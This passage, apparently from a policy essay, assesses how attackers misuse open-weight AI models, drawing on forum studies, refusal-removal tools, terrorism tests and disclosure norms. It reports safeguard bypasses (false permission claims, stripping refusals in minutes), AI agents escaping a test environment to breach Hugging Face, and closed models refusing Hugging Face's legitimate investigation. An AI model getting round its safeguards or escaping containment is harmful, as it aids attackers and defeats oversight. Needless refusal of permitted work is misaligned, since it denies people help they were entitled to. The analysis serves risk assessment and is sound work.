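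DeepSeek V4 Pro also seems to exceed the level that OpenAI tested. CAISI (2026) found that it performs about as well as GPT-5, a closed model released about eight months earlier. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reports no attempt to retrain the model for harm.

Kimi K3 is close to the best closed models of early 2026 on three of the biology tests that SecureBio used for gpt-oss. The scores below come from Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card for a smaller open model, and from Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*.

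| Test | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 58.9% | 51.9% | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 59.6% | 63.0% | 64.3% | 55.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 48.0% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 49.7% |

These tests measure knowledge, not success in a laboratory. But OpenAI's reassurance about gpt-oss relied on the model still performing below o3, and nobody can assume that Kimi K3 does.

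Meta judged Muse Glimmer itself to be of moderate or lower risk. It based the biology rating mainly on test scores, which were similar to those of other models that size and lower than those of larger open models. It inferred the cybersecurity rating from Muse Glimmer being broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which had received the same rating. Meta's card describes no maliciously retrained version. Unlike gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer can read images, and it runs on a consumer graphics card.

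An independent audit shows another problem with testing a model only as its developer serves it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found that Kimi K3 refused 70% of a set of harmless requests through Moonshot's own service but only 4% when another company ran the published weights. Agarwal attributes the difference to a filter on Moonshot's service, which an attacker with the weights can avoid. The weights alone still refused 86.5% of unsafe requests, so outside cybersecurity an attacker would still have refusals to remove. The audit is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed, and the test of the published weights also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Agarwal didn't retrain the model and says that neither set of results is an upper limit.

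During the audit, OpenAI cancelled Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use, after he had used its models to answer and grade biology questions. Independent testers who want to measure the worst case may run into the same controls as attackers.

The newer models differ in size from the gpt-oss model that OpenAI tested, which makes p harder to estimate for them. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 24 times as many. Retraining it would probably cost far more and need a more experienced team, so fewer attackers could attempt it. Muse Glimmer is about a quarter of the size of the gpt-oss model and should be much easier to retrain, but Meta's figures indicate that it has less knowledge of biology.

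## What attackers do with open models

OpenAI learned what a well-equipped laboratory could get out of an open model, but premises 2 and 3 of the argument concern criminals, terrorists and spies, who are assumed to look for dangerous capabilities and find them. There is now a fair amount of evidence about what these people do with AI, but most of it concerns closed models.

### What criminals tell each other

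Cybercriminals trade tools and advice on online forums, many of which researchers can read. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from such forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025.

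Software sorted these discussions into topics, and two researchers then read 3,203 of them closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models selected the rest by searching for talk of coding or hacking with AI. About 80% of its selections were relevant, but they would have been misleading on their own because they left out uses of AI that were far more common on the forums. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

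Hughes and colleagues found that AI had not widely lowered the skill barrier to cybercrime. People who could already program used it to save time on ordinary coding. Beginners got little from it, partly because they couldn't tell which part of the code was broken, and ready-made scripts on the forums served them better. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw. AI had made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which were already heavily automated.

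Forum users mostly discussed open models as a second choice. Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime. People claiming to be the developers of one admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot running on GPT-J 6B, an open model anyone could have used. After that, tricks for bypassing the big commercial chatbots' safeguards became harder to find and usually stopped working within a week. Forum users turned to sharing tricks for open models, which no company can update, but these models were generally much worse and slower, and needed a lot of computing power.

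Hughes and colleagues later added data up to July 10, 2026. By then many forum users had adopted Claude, Anthropic's closed model, for the routine programming that a criminal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI without expertise.

The forums are open to anyone, so the study misses invitation-only groups, people who communicate privately, and governments. Someone who is benefiting from AI also has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that if the gains were large, other people would be selling tools and guides based on them, as they have with earlier criminal techniques. That argument is persuasive for anything a beginner could buy and use, but less so for a professional gang that employs its own programmers and has no wish to help competitors.

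People who make child sexual abuse images are a clear exception. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that these offenders retrain open models for that purpose, partly to get around built-in restrictions. They want the output itself and can judge it by looking. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon can't check the answers so easily, which may be one reason there are few signs of similar retraining for other purposes.

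### Logs and exposed computers

*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports on logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers, where they had used AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. As on the forums, an attacker's existing skill largely determined the result. Beginners produced malicious programs that worked to some extent but couldn't improve them, while experts built sophisticated ones.

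Safeguards on commercial models look much weaker in the Talos logs than on the forums. Most of the time, an attacker in the logs simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. The difference may be due to sampling, since people who are stuck are more likely to ask for help on a forum, while the logs come from people who were already at work. Models also have difficulty distinguishing attacks from security testing because the two look much alike.

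An attacker who can get a leading closed model to help has little reason to download a weaker open one, but that could change if closed models became stricter. In one case Biasini describes, an attacker abandoned a model that refused and switched to an uncensored version, which did the job. How likely attackers are to turn to open models therefore depends partly on how well companies protect the closed ones.

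Over 293 days, two other security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, studied internet-accessible computers running open models through Ollama, a popular program for using a model on one's own machine. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, they could read the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, in roughly a quarter of cases. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm, such as hacking, fraud or harassment. They also found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards.

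The companies saw potentially harmful instructions in just under 2% of all the models they observed (7.5% of a quarter). The share used for crime could be higher or lower, because a model with harmful instructions may belong to a curious hobbyist, and a criminal can misuse a model with innocent ones. A careful attacker also wouldn't leave a model open to the internet for researchers to find.

The two companies also worried that criminals could take control of computers their owners had carelessly left exposed, and use them to write spam or fraudulent emails at the owners' expense. The cost of hardware, which put off some of the forum users, may therefore be less of an obstacle than it seems.

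### What terrorists have used

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models in 2026 with hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall. Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones, unless someone had removed their refusals, in which case they always failed. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 97 with its refusals intact and about 3 with them removed.

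Modified copies of popular open models are easy to get and usually appear within three days of the original's release. But an attacker may not need one. One ordinary open-weight model helped testers more than seven times as often when they called themselves researchers instead of terrorists.

The tests measured whether a model gave users what they asked for, not whether anyone could have carried out an attack with it. In an earlier pilot, Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for information that was already public. It used software to run equivalent web searches, then graded the difference between the search results and the models' answers. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in CTC Sentinel, reports that 15 of the 27 models in the pilot produced at least one answer about weapons that went beyond what the searches found. A single answer is a low threshold, but this comparison comes closer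 to measuring marginal uplift than a count of refusals would.

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, objected to treating every modified model as harmful. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. The models misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused to help, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead.

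CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This must refer to models with their refusals removed, because, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's records include more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance, linked to over 70 deaths.

The most detailed account of a terrorist group's use of AI also concerns ordinary chatbots. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, carried out 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that they described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Both factions had set up AI units, and the Islamic State had trained commanders to get around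 safeguards. Members asked about explosives, weapon repairs and logistics. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that one faction used AI to work out how to jump defensive trenches.

Juelich told AFP that terrorists had adopted AI "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Interviews can't establish how much the group's weapons improved, but they are good evidence for premise 2, because the group looked for help and trained people to find it. It used services available to anyone with a phone, and there is no sign that it retrained a model.

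Some researchers expect terrorists to stay with simple tools. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it spreads into everyday software, with effects that build up gradually. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, think tools that make planning easier are especially useful to scattered groups and lone attackers. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that the preference for simple tools could lead extremists to open models, because a model with no safeguards on a private computer is cheap, easy to use and hard to detect. Hosted chatbots are even easier to use at present, so the worry grows if those services start to catch or refuse more of the people who misuse them.

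Researchers have also begun to publish forecasts. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper, which Juelich co-wrote, in October. It ends with two imagined attacks and nine predictions that events could prove wrong. The imagined attacks aren't evidence that anyone will succeed, but the written predictions let readers check later whether defenders were preparing for the right kind of attacker.

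### Why private use goes unseen

Nearly all of these cases involve hosted services, partly because the companies running them can see how people use them. For example, ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes how Google found state-backed hackers researching their targets with Gemini and disabled the accounts and other resources of two groups. Nobody can monitor private copies of an open model in this way.

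Suppose, for illustration, that a company notices half of the serious misuse of its hosted model. If there were five cases, there would be a 97% chance that it noticed at least one, so finding none would be quite reassuring. If each case of misuse of a private copy had only a 1% chance of coming to light, there would still be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that nobody had heard of any after 100 cases. It would take about 300 cases to reduce that chance to 5%.

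The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that few attackers have tried to use private models. It is better evidence that few have succeeded on a large scale, at least in biology, because people would notice an outbreak even if they never learned which model the attacker had used. Cyberattacks are harder to interpret because intrusions are common and investigators usually see what happened on the victim's computers but not on the attacker's.

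A recent case shows that detecting an attacker's use of AI can depend on luck. In December 2026 Microsoft described an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider, reported in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Microsoft connected the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, an AI-powered security testing platform, because the attacker's server displayed the platform's control page. If the attacker had hidden that page, the intrusion might have left no clear sign of AI. CyberStrikeAI is open-source software but not a language model, so the case doesn't show that the attacker used open weights.

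Public reports can also exaggerate. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies, which sell protection, have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major trend. A lack of reported cases also isn't evidence for any particular number of hidden ones. A defender who says hundreds of groups are secretly retraining open models has no more evidence than a critic who says nobody is.

### Novices, criminals and states

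The evidence suggests that p, the chance that attackers succeed without help, varies widely by attacker and by stage of the work. Nobody has measured these chances, so the table gives rough judgements.

| Attackers | Get a model that won't refuse | Train a new dangerous ability into it | Use it in a serious attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Very likely | Very unlikely | Unlikely for any one person |
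| Skilled criminals | Very likely | Possible, but few seem to try | Fairly likely in cybercrime, unlikely in biology |
| States and well-funded groups | Almost certain if they want one | Likely | Likely, perhaps without needing the model |

For novices, p is high only at the first stage. They can download a model that someone else has modified, but on the forums they struggled to get working code out of AI, and in the 2025 laboratory trial it gave beginners little measurable help. But there are many more novices than experts. If 10,000 novices each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Defenders therefore can't ignore novices just because a typical one would fail.

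In cybersecurity, premise 3 is most plausible for skilled criminals. They know what to ask for, can correct a model's mistakes and can test the result on a real system. But because they are skilled, they gain less from open models, and so far they have mostly used them to do familiar work faster. They seem to have little interest in expensive retraining. According to ITPro, Google found that one criminal toolkit advertised as custom-made AI was a set of public models with their safeguards bypassed. Most criminals want money, so they have little reason to work on biological weapons.

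States and well-funded groups have the best chance of repeating tests like OpenAI's, because they can hire specialists and buy computing power. They also have the strongest reason to prefer private copies, since Google and other companies have caught state-backed hackers on hosted services. The published cases are modest. Google said such groups had not yet achieved a "paradigm shift" with AI. Anthropic reported that spies had used its coding assistant mainly to run existing hacking tools on a larger scale. A critic quoted by Hughes and colleagues thought many of those attempts had failed.

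A major power may gain little from an open model because it already has experts and weapons programmes, but a smaller state could gain more. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, has since come close to the best closed models of early 2026 on several biology tests, so the same doubt may now apply to an open model.

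Defenders worried about novices should test a model with its refusals removed and simple tools added, because a novice can do both. Expensive specialist training is realistic only for the last group in the table and perhaps a few of the best criminals, so a test showing that it works would not be evidence that attackers in general will do it.

### Whether agents can supply the missing skill

All of this assumes that the person using the model must supply much of the skill. An AI agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it carry out a series of actions on its own, might change that. A beginner who can't write or repair an attack could give the agent a goal and leave it to try one approach after another.

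The security company Palo Alto Networks found a Chinese cybercriminal attempting roughly this with a DeepSeek model. According to Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*, the criminal set up an agent that could act without asking for permission. It searched for vulnerable servers, chose among them and downloaded attack code that other people had published. When its first attack failed, it tried a different kind of target and failed again. The researchers were still impressed that it did in minutes what would normally take many hours. The criminal may have used DeepSeek's hosted service, in which case publishing the weights made little difference.

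The attack on the internet provider went much further. The intruder reached customers' records about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered, and put hidden access points on three more servers within 13 minutes. When a login or connection failed, the intruder quickly tried another method. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft considered the techniques largely familiar and couldn't tell how the human and the AI had divided the work. The case is the best evidence so far that agents can replace skill if a beginner was in charge, but if an expert was, it is another example of AI helping someone who was already skilled.

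Attackers' habits also seem to be changing. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a growing move from simple prompts to systems in which several agents work autonomously. In the forum discussions from the first half of 2026 that Hughes and colleagues read, people mostly used agents for dull administrative work. The researchers' conclusion about skill may therefore be going out of date, though Google also observes state-backed groups that don't discuss their methods on open forums.

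In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, found real vulnerabilities and broke into another company's systems. Biasini argues from this that the ability already exists and only malicious intent is missing. The agents ran on closed models, with safeguards deliberately relaxed and the resources of a leading laboratory. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind in cyber capability, as AISI has estimated, some could reach a similar level by early 2027. Kimi K3 has already completed a long simulated attack in one of ten attempts, without retraining.

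A novice's chance of succeeding at a cyberattack is probably rising, and it could approach a skilled criminal's even if the novice learns nothing. Biology is different because the novice would still have to do the laboratory work. Even in cybercrime, other tasks are often harder than breaking in. Hughes and colleagues found that criminal businesses depend more on organisation, dealing with customers and turning access into money than on technical skill. That may hold back a beginner who wants to get rich, but not one who only wants to do damage.

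## Whether published methods lower attackers' costs

Defenders who look for dangerous capabilities usually publish something about what they find. If attackers learn anything from it, they are more likely to find and use a capability (probability q) than if defenders had never looked (probability p). There is little evidence about what happens when someone publishes a way to add a dangerous ability to a model, but much more about refusal removal, which went from research papers to free automated software in about two years.

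### What defenders can publish

The table lists the kinds of publication open to a laboratory that has elicited a dangerous ability, from those that reveal little about its work to those that reveal nearly all of it. The entries are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Publication | What it saves an attacker | What it gives other defenders |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the capability exists | Doubt about whether to start looking | A reason to prepare |
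| A test score | Some of the work of choosing a model | A way to compare one release with the next |
| An outline of the method | Time spent on approaches that fail | Enough to criticise the test, but not to repeat it exactly |
| The training data | Expert work that may be very hard to replace | The means to repeat the test or improve it |
| Working code | Programming skill and time | A quick way to run the same test on other models |
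| The modified weights | Almost everything, including the cost of training | A chance to examine the result directly |

Even revealing that a danger exists can do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of al-Qaeda, which started a biological weapons programme because American concern about bioterrorism had drawn its attention to the idea. A similar warning about an AI model would probably reveal less, since anyone following the subject already expects strong models to know some biology and be able to write attack code.

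Different people benefit from different kinds of publication. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a new insight mostly helps capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less capable people, because a strong team could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help those who can't afford to train the model. The people who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A well-funded state laboratory may be able to discover it without help, and a complete beginner may be unable to use it unless it comes as a tool that needs no skill.

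OpenAI published scores for its retrained versions of gpt-oss, outlined the method and listed its biology data sources, some of which are public. It did not release the modified weights. Wallace and colleagues judged that the harm from such a general account would not outweigh the value of openness.

That judgement looks sound for refusal removal, since altered versions of other open models were already public. It is harder to assess for the biology training. The outline reports which approaches gained little, which could save a rich attacker money or discourage them from trying. But OpenAI withheld the specialist data it had built with experts, which a novice would probably find hardest to replace. That was the right choice by the standard of Lewis and colleagues, who argue that the parts of a dangerous project that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous to publish.

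### From research papers to a free tool

Removing a model's refusals was already within a hobbyist's budget when it still required knowing how to train a model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a study in which researchers used about an hour of computing on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every request it had refused. Another team, using 2024 technology, removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

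Research published in 2024 on how models refuse requests gave hobbyists another way to alter models. People needed a working knowledge of a model's internals to use this method, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs. In late 2025, a programmer released a free tool that automated it. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of all the newly altered models it identified that month.

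WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, says that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by the newer method, up from about 600 in 2024. Later in 2026, CBS News found more than 8,000 under the same search term. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once required a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

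The *Financial Times* used the tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. In the newspaper's investigation, reprinted by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the tool's author said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

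Some companies now remove even the need for a suitable computer. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes one that runs altered open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3, which customers can use through a web browser. The company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers and "move as fast as possible". It is working on ways to prevent violence but does not yet have robust identity checks. It could in principle monitor its customers for misuse.

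### What the counts measure

The author's three claims are self-reported, though the number of models is plausible. 10a Labs' figures imply that people made roughly 800 original models with the tool between November 2025 and early March 2026. Others typically repackage each one 2.4 times in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. That would make about 2,700 originals and copies by March, before the author spoke to the newspaper. But if he was counting copies, the number of distinct models is much smaller than 3,500.

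The Hugging Face totals have the same problem because they count listings. Across all kinds of refusal removal, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies. A tenfold rise in listings therefore doesn't mean attackers have ten times as many useful models. About 41% of the listings were for small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which fit on home computers but generally contain less knowledge than the largest open models.

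The 13 million downloads may come from fewer than 13 million users. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and that someone who runs a model on a fresh rented machine may download it again each time. His survey found 8,608 listings, but its search terms included "roleplay", so some of the models were probably meant for fiction or sexual chat.

Most people who use these models may not be attackers. Some are curious, some want pornography, and some are security researchers whose work ordinary models refuse to help with. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. General chatbots were the largest group. An AI model that 10a Labs used to classify the programs labeled 25% of them explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or hacking. No person checked a sample of the labels,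 so the true share could be much higher or lower. Some of the malicious programs may also have no users.

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models on requests such as those for election disinformation and criminal instructions. They complied with 80.0% of requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Compliance didn't depend on model size, so a small altered model may comply as often as a large one while containing less information about the subject.

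### What the tool added

Earlier methods already worked, so an attacker with modest technical skill gained only some convenience from the tool. It gave the most help to people who could not have altered a model themselves. After its release, the number of people or groups producing altered models rose from about 640 to at least 1,055, according to 10a Labs. Users of the tool were less likely than users of older methods to publish only one model.

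Production rose from about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before the tool to about 338 a month afterwards. Not all of this increase can be credited to the tool. In early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new models. People apparently made the rest, about 155 a month, in other ways, which is still well above the earlier average. That figure may be too high, because some listings don't say which method their makers used. But developers had also released many more open models for hobbyists to alter, so production would probably have grown without the tool.

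Use of altered models began to grow even earlier. The number of new GitHub programs built on them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared. 10a Labs links the rise to the spread of Ollama, which made altered models much easier to install. This suggests that, for most users, the availability of ready-made copies mattered more than the ability to alter a model themselves.

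The tool most clearly helps with speed and coverage, because people no longer have to wait for an expert to take an interest in a new or obscure model. It also makes takedowns less effective. Hugging Face no longer hosts the account that had published 936 of the compressed copies, but other copies of the models remain available, and anyone with the tool and the original model can make a new one. The tool's author told NPR that he was working to keep it available in case Hugging Face and similar sites removed altered models.

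Wider access matters more as models become more capable. Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out a serious attack, and each one who gets an unrestricted model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. If 1,000 of them get the model, the chance that somebody succeeds is 0.1%. If all 10,000 get it, the chance is 1%. If a stronger model raises each person's chance to one in 10,000, the same increase in access raises the overall chance from about 10% to 63%.

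A method that does little harm when first published can do a lot of harm later if it also works on stronger models. Lewis and colleagues advise authors to consider how dangerous information is likely to become as well as how dangerous it is now. Researchers who published on refusal removal in 2023 and 2024 were mostly working with models that couldn't help much with a serious attack. Anyone publishing a similar paper today would have to assume that people will apply its method to successors of Kimi K3.

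Defenders have benefited too. The published methods let a small laboratory test what a model knows instead of how often it refuses, without OpenAI's budget. They also showed developers and governments that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. But developers and governments largely understood this by the end of 2024, so a tool that makes the same alteration easier adds little to the warning. It mainly offers defenders convenience, which attackers get as well.

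### When disclosure favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019 because it feared mass-produced fake text. Some researchers were already arguing that attackers would develop such models anyway. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2, partly to show that an attacker could easily do the same. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, argued that malicious actors could build similar models and that studying the threat helped people prepare.

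Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing a method adds little danger if attackers would have discovered it themselves or can't use it. It adds little protection if defenders already know about the problem, or if a good solution doesn't exist or is too hard to spread. Publishing is most valuable when it tells defenders something new that they can act on quickly and easily. By this standard, publishing the later refusal-removal tools does little good, because defenders already knew about the problem and nobody can repair the models that are already public.

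They also warn against using the most capable attackers to judge whether a method would have been discovered independently. A state may have been able to work it out alone, but many weaker groups could not. Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from biology. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, defenders can share an easily discovered danger fairly freely, because those attackers probably know about it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, publicising even an easy discovery can be risky, because most of them may never have made it themselves.

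Attackers who want to remove a model's refusals include both people who could write the tool themselves and people who couldn't. Any competent programmer could write one, which is the usual defence of publishing it, but that defence doesn't apply to the far larger number of people who aren't competent programmers.

Researchers also argue that if they don't publish a result, another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this argument aside and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", because if everyone relies on the argument, everyone publishes. The rule suits a conference, a funder or a large company, whose policy affects many papers. It is harder on a lone researcher, who may withhold a useful result only to see a rival publish it a month later. That researcher has more reason to campaign for a common policy than to rely on withholding results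 alone.

### Software flaws, and why weights differ

People who publish attacks on AI models often appeal to computer security, where researchers routinely disclose software flaws. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, measured what happens after such a disclosure. They used records from 11 million computers whose owners ran Symantec security software and had agreed to share data, and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them.

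Before disclosure, an attack lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose, in the most extreme case by a factor of about 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras measured volume by counting distinct malicious files. Some of those were probably the same attack repackaged, but they doubted that repackaging could explain so large a rise. They had no comparable group of flaws that stayed secret, so they couldn't show how much the attacks would have grown without disclosure.

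Even so, the result exposes a weakness in the argument that attackers will elicit the capabilities anyway. In all 18 cases an attacker had already found the flaw, so p was already 1 and publication could not raise it. But after publication, many more criminals could use flaws that a few groups had kept secret and used against selected targets. A defender who asks only whether some attacker already has a method will miss this kind of harm.

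Others are also less certain to find the same flaw than people often assume. Shevlane and Dafoe thought attackers were fairly likely to discover software flaws independently, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. But Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports on a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND that suggests independent discovery is rare. A large program may contain many flaws, so two groups can search it for years and find different ones. Ways to remove a model's refusals are more likely to be found independently, because everyone who attempts it faces the same obvious obstacle and several methods work. Independent discovery may be rarer for a specialist ability that takes months of training to produce.

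Supporters of disclosing software flaws accept more attacks for a time because publicity pushes the maker to issue a fix. Suppose a secret flaw would lead to ten attacks a month for ten months, or 100 in all. If disclosure raises the rate to 100 a month but a fix ends the attacks after one month, the total is still 100. If the fix comes sooner, disclosure leads to fewer attacks than secrecy. If no fix is possible, disclosure leads to 1,000 attacks over the same ten months. In practice, attackers go on exploiting old flaws after a fix is released, because many people are slow to install it.

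Weaknesses in open-weight models are almost impossible to fix after release. Developers can use a published method to make their next model more resistant, for example by filtering its training data, but attackers keep the existing one. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the customs of his own field, computer security.

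The same difference affects the value of advance warning. Alice, which tested altered models with the *Financial Times*, did not tell Google, Meta or GitHub before sharing its findings with the newspaper. Advance warning of an ordinary software flaw gives the makers time to prepare a fix, but Google and Meta could have done little with that time because they can't recall their models. GitHub could have removed the tool, but it told the newspaper that it doesn't ban code merely because someone could use it to develop malware, since such code has educational and security value.

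Publishing can still help defence when the fix is made outside the model. If a laboratory discovers that an open model can find a particular flaw in hospital software, it can tell the software's maker privately, without publishing how it elicited the ability, and the maker can repair the flaw.

### What secrecy costs outsiders

Withholding details also makes a laboratory's claims harder to check. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin, an extremely powerful poison, and said existing antitoxins did not work against it. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, and the journal agreed because no treatment seemed to exist. According to Lewis and colleagues, withholding the sequence severely limited how many research groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted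 the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

In that case secrecy prolonged a false alarm. A developer that tests its own model and declares it safe could instead falsely reassure the public, and it has a commercial reason to prefer a finding of safety. For example, outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's paper whether better data would have made the retrained gpt-oss as good as experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are otherwise cautious about publishing, also accept that holding laboratories to account requires openness about research.

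But other laboratories corrected the error in the toxin case after receiving samples directly, so the case doesn't show that the scientists should have published the sequence. A developer could similarly let a few independent teams examine its data and retrained model under strict security. Each extra copy would increase the risk of theft, so sharing them makes most sense when the result will decide whether a model goes public. If a model is already public, outside teams with the money and skill can also repeat the retraining from the original weights.

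Some of what developers withhold would barely help an attacker. For example, the thresholds that METR asked OpenAI for would show what score would have stopped the release of gpt-oss, but not how to reach it, so the risk of helping attackers is a weak reason to keep them secret. The same applies to how long the testers worked, what they spent and how much each kind of training helped, provided they leave out the recipe. A rich attacker could use the cost figures to judge whether they could afford the work, but the figures would also be other defenders' best evidence of how many attackers could repeat it.

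## Whether early knowledge gives defenders time to act

Early knowledge reduces harm only if defenders can act on it before attackers strike. The share of harm averted, s, therefore depends on how much warning defenders get and how long they take to prepare. Some measurements of both now exist for cyberattacks, but very few for biological weapons.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. It compared two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with older closed models and found that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind. AISI's internal tests had put open models released between January and September 2025 at 6 to 10 months behind.

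Part of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. AISI grades each task by the experience a person would need to complete it. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security training, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

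AISI's other main test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that it later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was not among the best at hacking even when it came out. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks security skills or just can't sustain a long plan.

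The open models were cheaper to run. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts wouldn't help with a step the model can never complete. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

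AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated how far they lag behind closed ones. The study also couldn't show whether open models would soon match two stronger closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability.

### Newer open models

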